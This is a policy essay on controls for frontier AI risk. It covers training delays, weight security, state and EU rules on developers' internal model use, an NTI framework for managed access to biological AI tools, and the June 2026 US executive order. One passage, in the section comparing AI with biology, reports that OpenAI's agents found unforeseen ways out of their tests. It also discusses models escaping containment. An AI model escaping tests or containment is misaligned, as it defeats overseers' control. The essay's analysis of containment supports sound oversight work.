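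A developer can also delay training a model, or decide not to train it, which prevents every later risk from that model. Companies have begun to delay training runs. OpenAI paused a large one after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic delayed another to improve security. A government would have to know about a planned training run before it could require a delay. New York's law comes closest to providing this information, because a large developer must register with the state before it develops a frontier model there. But the developer only has to identify itself, and doesn't have to disclose what it plans to train.

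The bird flu and mousepox cases suggest that reviewing plans before training would catch some dangers and miss others, so approval to train cannot replace later tests.

### Security of weights

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) lists what a company would have to do to protect a very capable internal model: develop it on computers cut off from the internet, limit who could use it, install hardware that stops anyone from copying the weights out, watch for insider threats, and check its suppliers' technology. All this is expensive and slows work, while competition rewards the company that moves fastest.

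California requires large developers to publish a plan that covers the security of unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. This requirement is much weaker than the select agent rules, under which a laboratory cannot hold a listed pathogen until it has registered and the FBI has checked its staff. An AI company needs no comparable permission to store a model that might help thousands of people attack computer systems.

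### Laws on internal use

Three US states and the European Union have rules that cover a developer's own use of its models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act.

| Rule | Regular reports on internal use | Reports of serious incidents | Outside checks |
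|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Confidential summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act | The same, every three months | Within 72 hours | None, though developers must register |
| Illinois SB 315 | Regular summaries to the state emergency agency | Within 72 hours | A yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | A general safety framework, with detailed reports only for models placed on the market | Required even if the model is never released | Officials can request more documents |

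Unlike most US biology rules, these laws apply no matter who pays for the work. But Kwon and Casper found three gaps in the California, New York and EU rules, which they examined before Illinois passed its law.

The first gap is that it is unclear which internal uses the laws cover. In California and New York, a large developer must review its risk assessment before it releases a model or uses it "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so a model can move from experiment to daily work without a clear point at which the duty begins. The EU's AI Act probably covers models that a company puts into service for its own use, but nobody has tested that reading. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines catastrophic risk to include risk from developing or storing a model, as well as from using or releasing it. But its definitions closely follow those of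 the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so some of the same doubt may remain.

Another gap is timing. A company can retrain an internal model every day or connect it to new tools. Each change may look too small to report, and the company largely decides which ones matter. Quarterly summaries can also come too late, since the six weeks of internal use before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview could fall entirely between two of them. Incident deadlines help only after a company notices an incident. OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face breach would have met even a 72-hour deadline, because most of the delay came before OpenAI discovered its role in the breach.

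Finally, regulators cannot check what companies tell them. California and New York receive summaries of companies' risk assessments but not the test results behind them. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would let officials demand code, training data and weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. By contrast, nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and US drug regulators see clinical trial plans before the trials begin.

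Illinois's audit partly fills this last gap. It applies to developers with revenue above $500 million and has no equivalent in California or New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But a yearly compliance check may reveal little about a model that changes every week. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Kwon and Casper list stronger options, such as fines that rise with revenue or a ban on releasing products until the company's internal use meets the rules.

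*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), offers a more immediate improvement, a single report that would meet the requirements of California, New York and the EU. A developer would write one whenever it began using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, and would have to argue that this use was safe. The report could focus on the company's most capable or riskiest model, and details about insider threats would go to regulators in confidence.

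Reporting each time a model changes suits internal use better than reporting on a fixed schedule. The company would still judge its own model, so the report would be much more useful if an auditor could see the evidence behind it. Kwon and Casper describe, without endorsing, another option: a rule that depends on what a model does, such as whether the company relies on its work or gives it access to sensitive systems. Companies could dispute such a rule. A limit on the total computing power a model uses before review would be easier to check but might not track danger. Under either rule, staff may be the only people who can reveal a violation, so legal protection for whistleblowers matters more for internal models than for public products.

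### Managed access to biological tools

A developer that lets outsiders use a model can match its checks on users to the danger. Carter and Butchello (2026) set out such a system in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit. They based it on interviews with people who build, fund or study these tools. The required checks depend on how dangerous the tool is and on whether the user downloads it or uses it through a hosted service.

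| Risk level of the tool | Who may download the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| 4, high | Identified users with a specific project that needs the tool | Identified users who also have a reason to use the tool |

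A level 1 tool might predict whether two proteins will interact, while a level 4 tool might have been trained on data about dangerous pathogens and on new experiments showing how their variants behave. An institutional email address could be enough for access to a level 2 tool. At level 3, the developer would also check the person's identity and links to science, such as publications, and at level 4 it would confirm the project with a funder or colleague. Even these checks are less strict than those DNA suppliers often make for their riskiest orders, because an AI tool provides only information.

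People who use a hosted model face lighter checks because the host can watch for unusual requests, keep safeguards in place and cut off access. Hosting can also help more scientists use a tool, since they don't need their own powerful computers or the skill to install it.

No one has yet shown how much misuse the framework would prevent. It would do little against a respected scientist with a real project, such as the man the FBI blamed for the anthrax letters. It could also exclude honest researchers at new or poor institutions, especially in developing countries, whose credentials are harder to check. Small university teams may lack the money and staff to run it, and many journals expect scientists to release their tools openly. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders pay for shared platforms, though some foreign scientists might not trust one run by the US government.

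The experiments with Evo 2 suggest another weakness. A broad biological model that nobody has tested in a laboratory could fall into level 2, so an identified user could download it, train it on virus data and make it more dangerous. Managed access would therefore work better alongside limits on new pathogen data, and developers should consider what users could add to a model when choosing its risk level.

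### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A covered model's developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

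The tests cover only hacking, so a model that is dangerous in biology could still fall outside the review. The review also starts after internal use has begun. If it had applied to Mythos Preview and lasted the full 30 days, it would have started 12 days after Anthropic's staff got the model.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required licences without an existing law or a new one from Congress. But ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's newest models, and OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request until officials approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies can no longer safely refuse a "voluntary" request. The think tank often criticises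 the administration, but it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with public disclosure and court review.

The legal basis for the June action was weak. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls export law a strained fit and notes that the same administration had rescinded the rule that would have created an export category for model weights. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticizes officials for acting without formal tests or an agreed threshold. The government can clearly get a hosted model withdrawn, but companies have little way to know in advance what would lead to a withdrawal.

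The order does not mention open-weight models, but it could cover them, because a model qualifies by its hacking ability, regardless of how the developer plans to release it. Officials left the details to a separate framework, which they finished in August and did not publish. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports, citing three unnamed people, that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering open-weight models made by US companies. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), the framework was still secret in mid-October and its coverage was unclear. The exemption is likely, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

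If the reports are right, the government reviews models that developers can withdraw but exempts open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. NTI's framework does the opposite and places more requirements on users who download a model. The exemption may matter little for now, since the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who have little reason to join a voluntary US review. It would matter much more if a US company published the weights of a model that led the field. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out when officials previewed the rules.

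State laws do not have this exemption. In California and New York, a developer must publish a report on a frontier model's risks before making the model available to others, including by publishing its weights. The laws also formally apply to foreign developers whose models people in those states can use. But a state would struggle to fine a company with no staff or property in the United States, and a fine would not retrieve copies of the weights that people had already downloaded.

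Once a model's weights are public, the remaining controls are on what else people need to cause harm. Suppliers can refuse to sell DNA, but hacking needs no comparable material, so defenders have to repair the software that attackers would target.

### How far the comparison with biology holds

Anyone who has a model's weights can easily copy them. The smallpox programme worked because laboratories could give up their samples and nobody could easily replace them, so no such programme could work for an open-weight model. Before release, however, a company that keeps fewer copies has fewer to protect. Inventories help less than they do with pathogens, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the originals untouched.

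Models can also act by themselves. A virus may escape through a faulty air duct, but it cannot search for one as a model can. OpenAI's agents found ways out of their tests that staff had not foreseen. Vetting employees reduces deliberate misuse but does not stop a model from escaping. As in biology, AI developers should prepare containment before dangerous work begins, but they also have to test whether the model can defeat it. They should assume that a later model may defeat containment that held an earlier one.

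Because AI development is mostly privately funded, threatening to withdraw research grants would have little effect on developers. Britain's system is a more useful precedent because a regulator must consent to the riskiest work with modified microbes, whoever funds it. The state AI laws also apply regardless of funding, but they do not require consent. Britain's foot-and-mouth escape also suggests that reviewers should not depend on the organisations they review. This supports having AI developers audited by people they can't easily replace after a critical report.

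Biology policy also moves too slowly for AI. Illinois's first audits are due about 18 months after the governor signed the law, roughly three times as long as open-weight models took to match Mythos Preview. A law that names specific models or abilities may be out of date before it takes effect. Legislators can set duties and powers in law and let a technical body update the tests, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose for pathogen data.

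Some of biology's lessons apply to AI despite these differences. The botulinum case showed that a delay is of little use if the people building the defence cannot get the dangerous material. Likewise, the delay gained by restricting a model is of little use if a hospital that needs the model cannot get it. Laboratories learn from accidents only when someone reports them, so AI developers need a shared standard for reporting failures, including those that harmed no one.

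### The case for each kind of control

Controls on developers can act before anyone outside the developer has a copy of the model. They are the only controls on the list that could have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the public had no part in it. They are also practical while only a few companies can train the strongest models. A regulator with access to those companies' tests could require better security or a pause, which would leave less risk for later safeguards to address. The main difficulty is that one country's regulator cannot control developers elsewhere, so strict domestic rules would leave much of the misuse risk in place once a foreign open-weight model matched the domestic ones.

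Limits on outside access are quicker to set up and easier to correct. A developer can block one user or one dangerous capability without cutting off everyone else, and can loosen the rules the next day if they prove too strict. Such limits may stop a casual criminal for several months, which gives defenders time to prepare. Most of that benefit ends once an open-weight model has the same capability.

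Controls on physical inputs and better defences can work without anyone knowing which model an attacker used or where it came from. A DNA supplier can refuse an order placed by an insider or by an AI agent acting on its own. Masks and cleaner air would also help against a natural pandemic or a laboratory accident, so they would be worth the spending even if AI misuse turned out to be rare. This approach is the most durable of the three, and in biology it should come first. However, it is slow and needs funding every year, and in software it depends on maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle.
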